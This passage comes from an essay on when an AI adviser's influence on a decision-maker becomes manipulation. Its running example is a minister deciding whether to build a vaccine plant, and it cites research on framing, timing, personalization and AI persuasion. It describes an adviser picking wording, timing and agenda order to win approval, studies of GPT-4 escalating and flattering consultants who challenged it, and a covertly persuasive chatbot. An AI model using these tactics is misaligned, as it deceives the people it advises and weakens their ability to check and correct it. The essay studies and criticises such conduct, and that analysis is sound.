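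It is much less clear that talking about deaths would persuade her to build a plant in the first place. Building is sure to cost money, while refusing is a gamble that no epidemic will come. People tend to gamble when they are thinking about losses, so a briefing that dwells on deaths might even make her more likely to refuse. The adviser would have to find out which wording worked, and a company whose system advised thousands of officials could do so by trying both.

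The same protection can also be framed as partial or complete, rather than in lives saved or lost. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that would cut a person's risk of disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when it was described as "effective in half the cases" than when it was described as fully protective against one of two equally likely strains of virus, though the benefit was identical. A minister might similarly prefer a plant that could defeat one family of viruses completely to one that halved the risk from all of them.

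### How well the result has held up

The framing effect is real, but usually smaller than in the original 1981 experiment. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2014 with 6,271 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and about half its original size overall. *Online panels in social science research* compared several groups of online participants. Across the groups, 64% to 74% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 37% to 43% did when they were described as deaths.

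Some psychologists have objected that the two descriptions aren't equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be. *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, reports that the effect persists with precise wording.

*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a more troubling exception from the Covid-19 pandemic. In autumn 2020, a survey asked 1,000 Americans to choose a coronavirus policy for their own state. The gap between the two frames was only about 5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. But most other replications from 2020 did find the effect, and in this survey it seemed larger, if anything, among people who knew someone who had died of Covid. The result therefore doesn't establish that people resist framing when a decision feels real to them.

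Experience may not protect a minister from framing effects. Gaines quotes Kahneman recalling that Tversky tried the problem on public-health officials, including "people who make decisions about vaccines", and that they were susceptible too. They responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned of the inconsistency. This is an anecdote rather than a published experiment, but the officials' jobs were very close to the minister's.

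Researchers wrote the wording in all these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues instead had AI models do the reframing, telling them to appeal to participants' moral values, but this worked less well than simply telling them to persuade. Improvised reframing may therefore be fairly weak in conversation. An adviser that already knew which wording had worked on similar people might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

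### If some frame is unavoidable

Some defenders of nudges argue that framing can't be manipulative because nobody can avoid it. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Since she will influence the patient whatever she does, these defenders see no reason to object if she picks the wording that leads to the better choice.

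The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies with an example. A man on his way to a job interview is in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, people are always subject to some accidental influences, but that doesn't make it legitimate to influence them like this on purpose.

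A defender of nudges could point out that the rival loses a job, while the surgeon's patient gets a useful operation. This is a fair distinction, but a defender who justifies the surgeon's wording because it helps the patient has given up the original argument, which was that the wording is acceptable because it is unavoidable.

The objection has a stronger version. The passenger could have stood still and bumped people only by accident, but a surgeon who knows how patients react can't choose her words without foreseeing their effect. This is even more true of an AI adviser that can predict the minister's reaction to every phrase.

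But a speaker can foresee an effect without choosing words to produce it. The surgeon could use her hospital's standard wording, or toss a coin to choose the wording. A developer could make its adviser report deaths before survivors for every project, whether or not the adviser supports it. The framing would still affect the minister, but it would no longer depend on which option the adviser supports. Her officials could check this by asking the adviser to argue once for the plant and once against it using the same figures, then comparing how it described them.

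### Frames as information

Another defence of framing is that it is not a trick. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that logically equivalent statements can give a listener different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. For example, people who call a glass half empty have often just watched someone drink from it, so the description suggests that the glass was fuller before.

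One of their experiments used weighted dice with black and white sides. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if one side of the die was black, but 36% did so if five sides were black. They tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected. Listeners pick up on such habits. If most operations of a certain kind have a 95% survival rate, a surgeon describing one with a 90% rate is more likely to say "10% mortality" than "90% survival", so a patient who doesn't know the usual rate is right to find the first phrase more worrying.

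Suppose a speaker is choosing between two phrases, A and B, and C is some fact that matters to the listener. If the speaker is more likely to say A when C is true than when it is false, then C is more likely to be true if she says A than if she says B. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

The minister would be right to react to the frame if, for example, she had learned that her officials quote a design's success rate 80% of the time when they think well of it, but only 30% of the time when they don't, and otherwise quote its failure rate. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that an official thinks well of a design. If he tells her that 90% of its batches pass inspection, her confidence should rise to 73% (0.8 divided by 0.8 + 0.3). If he tells her instead that 10% of them fail, it should drop to 22%.

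This is a less certain explanation of the 1981 experiment. Sher and McKenzie gave people the full facts about the two disease programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording was a clue to the speaker's preference. But Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether such clues play an important part in choices of this kind.

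The philosopher Neil Levy goes further in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, arguing that well-designed nudges give people reasons. In his view, a frame or a default option often works as an implicit recommendation, and following advice is not irrational. He discusses an experiment in which 54% of lung specialists ordered a scan for an imaginary patient, but only 29% of another group cancelled a scan that someone had already ordered. The researchers saw this as bias, but Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

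This is a good defence of many human habits. It also means we can't call every framing effect an error, or call an adviser manipulative just because its wording influenced the minister.

### When an AI picks the frame by its effect

The defence depends on a connection between the words a speaker chooses and what the speaker believes. An adviser that picks whichever phrase will get the minister's approval breaks that connection. It will tell her that 90% of batches pass inspection whether it thinks the design is excellent or terrible, so the phrase is no evidence of its opinion, and her confidence that it thinks well of the design should stay at 50%. If she reacts as she would to one of her officials, her confidence will rise to 73%. The adviser is exploiting a habit that serves her well with people whose choice of words reflects what they believe.

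The scan example would change in the same way if software had ordered the scan because doctors rarely cancel existing orders, since the order would then give no information about the patient. Levy accepts that people can use nudges to present bad reasons, and that this undermines a person's autonomy much as lying does. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, warns that even when people reason well in response to a nudge, its designers can rely on that reasoning to lead them toward the designers' own ends.

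People also choose wording for its persuasive effect. When Sher and McKenzie asked participants to persuade someone to choose the certain option, the participants tended to use the more effective lives-saved wording. The wording lobbyists and salesmen use is therefore already a weak guide to what they believe, and most ministers know to discount what they hear from them. An adviser whose job is to inform a minister has less excuse for choosing words this way.

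If an adviser promotes only projects it believes in, a decision-maker can infer from its favourable wording that it supports a project. But the adviser could say so plainly. Once it has said "I recommend building the plant", the favourable wording adds no information, and she may count the same recommendation twice without noticing.

Knowing all this would only partly protect her. Tversky and Kahneman later compared framing effects to perceptual illusions, which often persist after people learn how they work. She could decide to ignore the adviser's choice of words and still find 400 deaths harder to accept than 200 survivors.

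### Giving both frames

Giving both descriptions, so that the minister reads that 200 people will live and 400 will die, reduces the effect of framing but does not eliminate it. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults, using choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete descriptions, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain frame and 47.5% of the time in the loss frame. When the descriptions spelled out the good and bad results of both options, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the gap shrank from about 24 points to 10.

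This may be partly because even these complete descriptions had a slant. In the gain frame, people read that some would be saved and others would "not be saved", while in the loss frame some would die and others would "not die". DeKay's best explanation of the remaining gap is that phrases like "400 people will not be saved" feel less extreme than "no people will be saved".

An adviser could avoid this by using "saved" and "die" together, as Gaines did with a third group in the pandemic survey. But people who read both chose the certain option somewhat more often than those who read only about lives saved, and much more often than those who read only about deaths. Giving both frames therefore also influences the choice.

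It also leaves the adviser to decide which frames to include. Sher and McKenzie point out that any statement has endless equivalents. In a country of 50 million people, a cost of 400 million is also 8 per person, and 12,000 deaths is about one person in 4,200. An adviser that favored the plant could give the cost per person and the deaths as a total, and still describe the deaths in terms of both victims and survivors. The adviser should at least put costs and benefits on the same scale.

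For an important decision, the adviser could ask the minister to choose under one description and then, a day or two later, under the other. If she gives the same answer both times, the wording probably matters little. If she prefers the conventional design when she reads about survivors and the experimental one when she reads about deaths, the adviser should tell her so. It can't tell her which answer is correct because, as Gaines notes, a dislike of risk is a taste, not an error. Fear can be too strong for the danger, but there may be no right amount of caution for the adviser to steer her toward. She would have to work out for herself why she wanted to take the gamble one day and not the other.

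## Timing, persistence and personalization

An adviser's timing, persistence and knowledge of the minister can all affect what she decides, even if the evidence and the wording stay the same. An honest adviser might present the same choice to her in different words on two different days, to see whether her answer depends on the wording, while a less honest one might present it on the day she is most likely to say yes.

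### The right moment and the weak moment

There are good reasons to wait before raising a subject. If a minister is hurrying to a vote, a sensible official waits to bring up a 400 million vaccine plant until she has read the papers, has an hour free and can ring the finance ministry with questions. She is then more likely to find whatever is wrong with the proposal.

An adviser could instead wait until eleven at night, after a long debate in parliament, and ask for her signature then. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the adviser would lose if she decided the next morning. It would lose nothing if it had chosen the time so that she could think, but it would lose most of its advantage if it had chosen the time because she was exhausted.

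The hospital visit is a harder case. The minister has just seen full wards and talked to doctors, so she may understand the proposal better than she would at her desk, but she may also be too upset to think about the cost. If the adviser raises the plant that evening and she still has until Friday to decide, the visit can inform her decision. If it asks her to sign on the drive back, it is probably relying on her distress. Its timing would also be suspect if it never raised spending decisions after visits that pointed the other way, such as one to a clinic that had closed for lack of money.

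Commercial products can use timing too. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a working paper on AI companions that use a user's goodbye as an opportunity to keep her online longer. She has already decided to leave, so a message at that moment is an attempt to reverse her decision.

### Worn-down self-control

In 2014, the philosopher Michael Cholbi used the theory of ego depletion to suggest why weak moments might matter. The theory holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that exertion temporarily uses up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, a depleted person might form intentions that don't reflect her considered values, because her resistance to temptation has worn down. This would help the trickery account with cases like nagging, since someone who nags the minister may leave her with a faulty intention without giving her a false belief.

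*Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) applies the theory to marketing and argues that exploiting depleted willpower is wrong for the same reason as spiking someone's drink to impair her judgment. The comparison best fits a manipulator who causes the depletion, such as an adviser that fills the minister's afternoon with trivial approvals before presenting the plant. An adviser that only waits for a tiring day is more like a salesman who looks for customers who are already drunk.

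*Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, a reply to Cholbi, accepts that depletion may happen but denies that it rules out a role for character. It objects that the experiments didn't control for people's judgments about what was best overall. For example, someone who gives up on a dull task may have decided it wasn't worth more effort.

The evidence that using self-control depletes it has held up poorly. In a typical experiment, some participants do a task that demands self-control, and then everyone does a second one. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, report that their earlier analysis of the published studies found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which would mean that the average depleted participant did worse than about 73% of the control group. But another team found signs of bias among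 the smaller studies, and correcting for it brought the effect close to zero. Then 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and failed to reproduce the effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also found no depletion in data from Many Labs 3, another large replication project.

Ego depletion is so hard to reproduce that it is a weak basis for a theory of manipulation, though it still has defenders, and there are reasonable objections to the replications. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, argues that the 23 laboratories used too weak a task. In the original version, participants got used to crossing out every "e" in a text and then had to break the habit by following complicated rules. The replication kept the rules but left out the step that formed the habit. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence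 of Ego Depletion*, argue that a later test at many sites didn't settle the question either.

Cholbi's moral point still holds in a narrower form. The experiments tested short laboratory tasks, not a sixteen-hour day, and a minister can't assess a long report in ten minutes whether or not willpower runs out. Since Rudinow's definition requires only a *supposed* weakness, an adviser that waits for her willpower to run out is trying to manipulate her even if willpower doesn't work that way.

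### Arranging the situation

An adviser that manages the minister's diary or drafts her agendas can influence a decision without saying anything about it. The political scientist William Riker called this kind of tactic "heresthetic" and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". One tactic he studied is the poison pill amendment, a clause added to a bill so that its supporters can no longer vote for it.

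Rudinow's malingerer, who got a hospital bed by threatening to climb a water tower, did something similar to the psychiatrist. He didn't fool her, but hospital rules required her to admit him once the police asked. The trickery account therefore explains what he did to the police but not to her.

The order of an agenda can work in the same way. Suppose the vaccine plant goes to a committee of three other ministers, who can build it, buy cancer scanners or save the money. They rank the options as follows:

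| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Plant | Scanners | Save |
| Education | Scanners | Save | Plant |
| Finance | Save | Plant | Scanners |

The committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, and the ministers always vote for whichever option they prefer. If they start with scanners against saving, scanners win by two votes to one, and the plant then beats scanners by two to one. If they start with the plant against scanners, the plant wins, but saving then beats the plant. Whichever option comes in last always wins, so an adviser can get the plant chosen just by putting it last.

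This can work even when every minister is right about vaccines and costs, though they may wrongly assume that the result reflects the preference of the committee as a whole. They can argue about the order if the adviser explains the problem beforehand, but if it silently picks the order that suits it, it has in effect made the decision for them.

When one minister decides alone, the adviser can arrange who briefs her and when. If the vaccine experts get the first hour of her day and the finance ministry gets the last ten minutes, she may have made up her mind before she hears about the cost. Timing becomes manipulation when the adviser creates a shortage of time so that nobody can examine its case. For example, it could finish its report on Monday and hold it back until Thursday evening when she has to decide by Friday. Even if every page is accurate, her officials would have lost three days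 to check it. Telling her about a real deadline, such as a builder's offer that expires on Friday, is different because she needs to know about it.

Arranging a situation can also influence someone's mind, as when Iago plants the handkerchief. Holding back the report changes only the minister's schedule, but it works by leaving her unable to think the proposal through. Claudia Mills would reserve "manipulation" for some of the tactics that act on a person's mind. This would exclude the voting order, though the committee would still have good reason to complain about it.

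### Coming back to the subject

An official who brings up the plant again because a new study has come out is doing his job, even if the minister is tired of hearing about it. The Stanford entry considers someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has said she doesn't want them. This seems excessive but not manipulative. The adviser that nags the minister all week, by contrast, has nothing new to say.

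Persistent persuasion can also be covert. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform that 3,160 American voters used for several weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but only in passing and when a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

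Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

The stealthy chatbot had few opportunities to influence its users. Basic income never came up with about 40% of them, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would still be only about 0.057 standard deviations. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. In a separate test, they found that the effect of a chatbot presenting social media positively fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks, but a similar decline would not close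 the tenfold gap.

This is only partly reassuring for the minister. Her adviser has plenty of openings, because they talk about health policy, and nothing prevents it from arguing for the plant openly. The experiment also suggests that how strongly something influences people is a poor guide to whether it is manipulation. The secret campaign had very little effect even though it was manipulation on most accounts, and an open conversation can have a much larger effect while still being rational persuasion.

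### When the user pushes back

Persistence matters most when the minister raises an objection. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports on a study involving 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI model's analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work while using it to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. GPT-4 first answered challenges with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but didn't change its conclusion. If they kept going, it combined claims about its own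 credibility with further arguments and attempts to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it flooded them with data they hadn't asked for.

Classifying replies shows how the model argued, but not how much any tactic influenced the consultants. The consultants also decided when to object and how hard. Those who pushed hardest had longer conversations, which gave the model more chances to use every kind of tactic, so we can't be sure that the pressure caused the escalation. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, blames a design meant for "adoption and stickiness", but a study of GPT-4 alone can't establish that. Downes (2026) complains that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If there was none, standing by a recommendation was not obviously a mistake.

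An adviser should sometimes keep its recommendation after an objection. Suppose it values a plant's benefits at 450 million and its cost at 400 million, and the minister notices that it left out maintenance. The plant is still worth building if maintenance costs 20 million, and the adviser should say so. If maintenance costs 80 million, the total cost rises to 480 million and the recommendation should change. An adviser that thanks her for spotting the error, adds six new tables and recommends the plant in either case is no longer responding to reasons. Giving in to every objection would be just as bad, because the minister could then get the adviser to drop good advice simply by persisting.

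An apology normally suggests that someone has reconsidered, so if the adviser apologises for the missing 80 million without redoing the calculation, the minister may think it has dealt with her objection when it hasn't. Walsh's advice to check facts outside the chat is sensible, because the minister's officials can add up the costs without arguing with the adviser.

### Fitting the explanation or finding the weak spot

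Good teachers personalize what they say. If the minister used to be an accountant, the adviser could compare the growth of an epidemic to compound interest. If she used to be an epidemiologist, the adviser could go straight to the doubtful assumptions in the model. In both cases, it uses what it knows about her to make its argument easier to check.

Now suppose that her predecessor lost office after a scandal and she fears the same will happen to her. The adviser mentions public inquiries in every briefing on the plant. The risk of an inquiry may be real, but the adviser brings it up because she can't think calmly about it. This is manipulation on Rudinow's account, because the adviser exploits a weakness, and probably on Klenk's too, because the adviser uses the reminder without regard to whether it shows her any reason to build the plant.

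Knowing about a decision-maker's weakness isn't a problem in itself. If the adviser has noticed that she clings to the first number she hears, it could ask for her estimate before giving its own.

An adviser that appeals to a decision-maker's values is harder to judge. If a minister cares about rural hospitals and a proposed plant would supply them sooner, the adviser should tell her, because she would want to consider that advantage. But suppose it tells the finance minister that the plant will save money in the long run, and tells her that the plant is worth having even at a loss. Each hears an appealing argument, and neither learns that the adviser has given the other an incompatible one. Personalization makes such inconsistency easy to hide, since nobody else sees the same briefing.

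### Does personalization work?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which reports on 600 short online debates with 900 people, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against a stranger or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

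GPT-4 with this information was clearly more persuasive than human opponents without it. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher with GPT-4. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64.4% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 increased the odds by 21.9%, which could easily have been chance. Human debaters did no better with the information than without it.

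Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. This comparison isolates the effect of personalization, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changes the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The estimated gain in odds is 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%. With only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the experiment was too small to settle whether personalization made it more persuasive.

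Larger experiments have found little benefit. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalizing and found an average gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and never more than one point. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers. But in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that this doesn't prove personalization can't work, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes more favourable results from messages that ChatGPT adapted to people's psychological profiles, although the size of the effect varied by personality trait and subject.

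These findings conflict less than they seem to. The debates clearly showed that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people who lacked it. That advantage reflects GPT-4's general skill as well as anything the information added. A small benefit from the information itself would fall well within the corrected interval.

Even without a profile, a model learns about the other person during the conversation. If the minister says the plant costs too much, any competent adviser will address the cost, whether or not it has been given her age. A profile may have mattered more in the debates, where GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each of three stages.

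When messages are tailored to individuals, wrong guesses about some people can cancel out the gains from right guesses about others. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), on appeals for donations, found that personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Messages personalized for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that tailoring adds 3 points for the 60% of people whom a model profiles correctly and subtracts 3.5 points for the other 40%. The average gain would be only 0.4 points, although most people would have moved much further. An AI adviser that had worked with a minister for two years would presumably misjudge her less often than a model given six facts about a stranger.

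The system might also detect how the minister was feeling at that moment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk to a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others. The study was very small and didn't check whether the chatbot read people's emotions correctly. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, so a more assertive style may explain part of the difference. But secretly using such signals to find the moment when the minister's resistance is lowest would be manipulation on almost any account, even if it didn't work.

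Regular use may build trust even without personalization. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had access to earlier conversations or to a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, while others had neither. How close people felt to the model, and how useful and competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The minister may therefore come to trust an adviser simply because she talks to it every day, even if it has no information about her private fears.

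If her adviser personalizes its briefings, she could ask it for the version it would give a colleague who disagreed with her. The examples and level of detail might well differ. But if the main reasons for building the plant also differed, she should ask which of them the adviser relied on when it decided to recommend the plant.

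## When the adviser reasons far better than the person it advises

Asking an adviser which reasons it relied on helps the minister only if she can judge them, and she may not be able to if it reasons far better than she does. The distance between what the adviser can know and work out and what she can check is the capability gap. One argument holds that a wide enough gap makes rational persuasion impossible:

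1. Rational persuasion respects people because they can assess the reasons someone gives them.
2. Across a wide enough capability gap, people can't tell a sound argument from a flawed one that looks sound.
3. An argument from the adviser therefore works on them whether or not it is sound.
4. So even an honest argument no longer counts as rational persuasion.

A teacher can show a ten-year-old a "proof" that 1 equals 2, with a division by zero hidden in the middle. The child follows each line and finds nothing wrong. If the teacher then gives a valid proof that there is no largest prime number, the child will probably accept that too. The teacher is honest the second time, but the child would have agreed even if the proof had been invalid.

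The argument is troubling because it doesn't depend on the adviser doing anything wrong. The adviser could disclose every study, avoid slanted wording and give the advice on a quiet morning, and the minister might still be in the child's position.

### Relying on a doctor

People often act sensibly on advice they can't assess. A patient with cancer may grasp roughly why her oncologist recommends one drug over another. She can't check the pharmacology, but she can assess the oncologist. Her trust is reasonable if it depends on how reliable he is, so that she would look elsewhere if his patients did unusually badly or a second specialist disagreed with him. Persuasion can therefore respect people because they can assess its source, even when they can't assess the reasons.

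A surgeon's track record is fairly easy to check. The surgeon may have done the same operation 500 times, the results show up within weeks, and the hospital counts the deaths. An adviser on a standby vaccine plant has no comparable record, because both such plants and serious epidemics are rare. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an epidemic in the next ten years at 5%, another puts it at 40%, and the minister thinks they are equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without an epidemic, her confidence in the first adviser should rise from 50% to only 61% (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.60).

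An adviser can have a better record on some parts of a decision than on others. If it has estimated the cost of 100 public buildings without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that it makes such errors in fewer than about 3% of similar cases, so the minister can reasonably trust its estimate of construction costs. That record is much weaker evidence that its forecast for a disease nobody has seen is accurate, and it is no evidence about how many lives would justify spending 400 million.

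A good record can also mislead. In Gorin's example, a man who plans to lie to his friend first gives her two months of excellent advice so that she will believe him later. An adviser might likewise be reliable on small matters and unreliable on a decision it recognised as important. Patients have some protection against this because licensing boards and colleagues also monitor doctors. A minister would want someone other than the supplier to keep her adviser's record, and to include some large decisions in it.

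### Answers that are easy to check

People can sometimes check the advice of an adviser who reasons far better than they do. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can confirm within a minute or two that a completed grid has the digits 1 to 9 in every row, column and box. Similarly, the minister's officials might be unable to design the best timetable for delivering vaccine to 300 hospitals, but they could check whether a proposed timetable sent one lorry to two places at once.

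Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person may accept a claim whose supporting argument she couldn't have produced. She asks the model for details and checks them one at a time, rather than relying on its account of how it reached its answer, which can be plausible without being accurate. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails or she runs out of time. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Choosing at random what to check can provide that.

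Suppose the adviser's briefing on the plant contains 400 figures, of which 40 are wrong. If officials check 29 figures at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But if only one figure is wrong, they have about a 7% chance of finding it, and the whole recommendation might depend on that figure.

More checking also makes the minister more likely to reject a good briefing. If officials wrongly mark a correct figure as an error 2% of the time, a flawless briefing has only a 56% chance of passing all 29 checks. They could recheck whatever failed, but that takes time too. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which the right number of checks depends on the reviewer's expertise and fatigue.

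Dividing an argument into small steps doesn't guarantee that people can judge it. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The method also applies only to statements that are definitely true or false, such as "This timetable has no clashes." "The country should build the plant" combines checkable facts with a forecast and a judgment about what lives are worth in money. The claim that people can't tell sound arguments from flawed ones is false for the timetable but much more plausible for the forecast, where an error could lie in an assumption that no official would think to question. Greater skill at reasoning may not entitle the adviser to decide what lives are worth.

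### Refusing to be argued into things

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends people who ignore arguments they can't refute. Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and finding it obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. This stopped when he read other crackpots, who were almost as convincing and whose theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, so he chose to believe the professors.

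This is good reasoning about probability. Suppose the minister is again 30% confident in the plant. If the adviser could make a convincing case for 90% of good plants and 90% of bad ones, a convincing case is no evidence either way, and she should stay at 30%. If it could make one for 90% of good plants but only 60% of bad ones, her confidence should rise to 39%, which is still not enough for her to approve.

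Alexander admits the policy has a drawback. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that a belief everyone shares is false. The drawback is more immediate for a minister. If she ignores every warning that is strange and hard to check, she may ignore a true one about a new kind of epidemic, and some of the people she is responsible for may die.

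Under this policy, she also keeps whatever she believed before the adviser spoke, which may have come from a lobbyist. Someone who knows that she dismisses baffling arguments can exploit the policy too. An adviser that wanted her to refuse the plant could present the case for building it so obscurely that she dismissed it.

Alexander's way of escaping may help her more than his conclusion. She could ask the adviser for its best case for the plant and, in a separate conversation, its best case against. If both convince her, she should stop treating her own conviction as evidence and look at records and checks instead. If one case is clearly weak, that is some evidence against the side it defends, provided the adviser tried equally hard both times.

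### Trust that feels like understanding

Even if the minister can't tell whether an argument is sound, it doesn't follow that the adviser's arguments will persuade her whether or not they are sound, because an honest, competent adviser discards flawed arguments before she hears them. Similarly, a child can't tell a valid proof from a trick, but a conscientious teacher would never offer the trick in earnest, so the child ends up believing only what the teacher has good reason to teach. The adviser's influence may likewise track reasons because of how it chooses its arguments, even if the minister can't follow them.

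When an adviser reasons far better than the decision-maker, her protection comes from its honesty, and it makes sense for her to rely on its record. It seems best to accept that this isn't rational persuasion, which requires reasons she can weigh and reject. But it doesn't seem to follow that it is manipulation, because someone who knowingly relies on an expert for good reasons is reasoning well.

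A decision-maker may not realize that she is trusting the adviser rather than evaluating its reasoning. Five clear pages on how the disease spreads may leave her feeling that she understands the epidemiological model when she has understood only the prose. She may then skip the second opinion she would have sought had she known she was relying on trust. Zhang and colleagues mention research on fact-checking in which explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

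An honest adviser should tell the decision-maker which parts of its case she can check and which she must take on trust. It might say that her officials can verify the building costs by Friday but can't verify the forecast. Admitting this would make the briefing less persuasive, so an adviser trained only to win agreement would have no incentive to do it.

### A contest with champion debaters

Experiments can partly show how far AI systems have already opened such a gap. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The researchers told the models to persuade mainly by providing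 information, and compared every persuader with a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies everyone would argue about, and each spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best could win £1,000. The debaters later had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but any improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

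In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The donations were real money, though very small amounts. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that giving away part of a pound may tell us little about ordinary donations.

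The participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

This only partly supports the worry that people can't tell good reasons from bad ones. Most of the participants could presumably have looked up a doubtful figure if they had taken the time, whereas the capability-gap argument concerns reasoning that people couldn't assess even with plenty of time.

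### Would a slower adviser help?

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI models limited to roughly human length and speed. An ordinary AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

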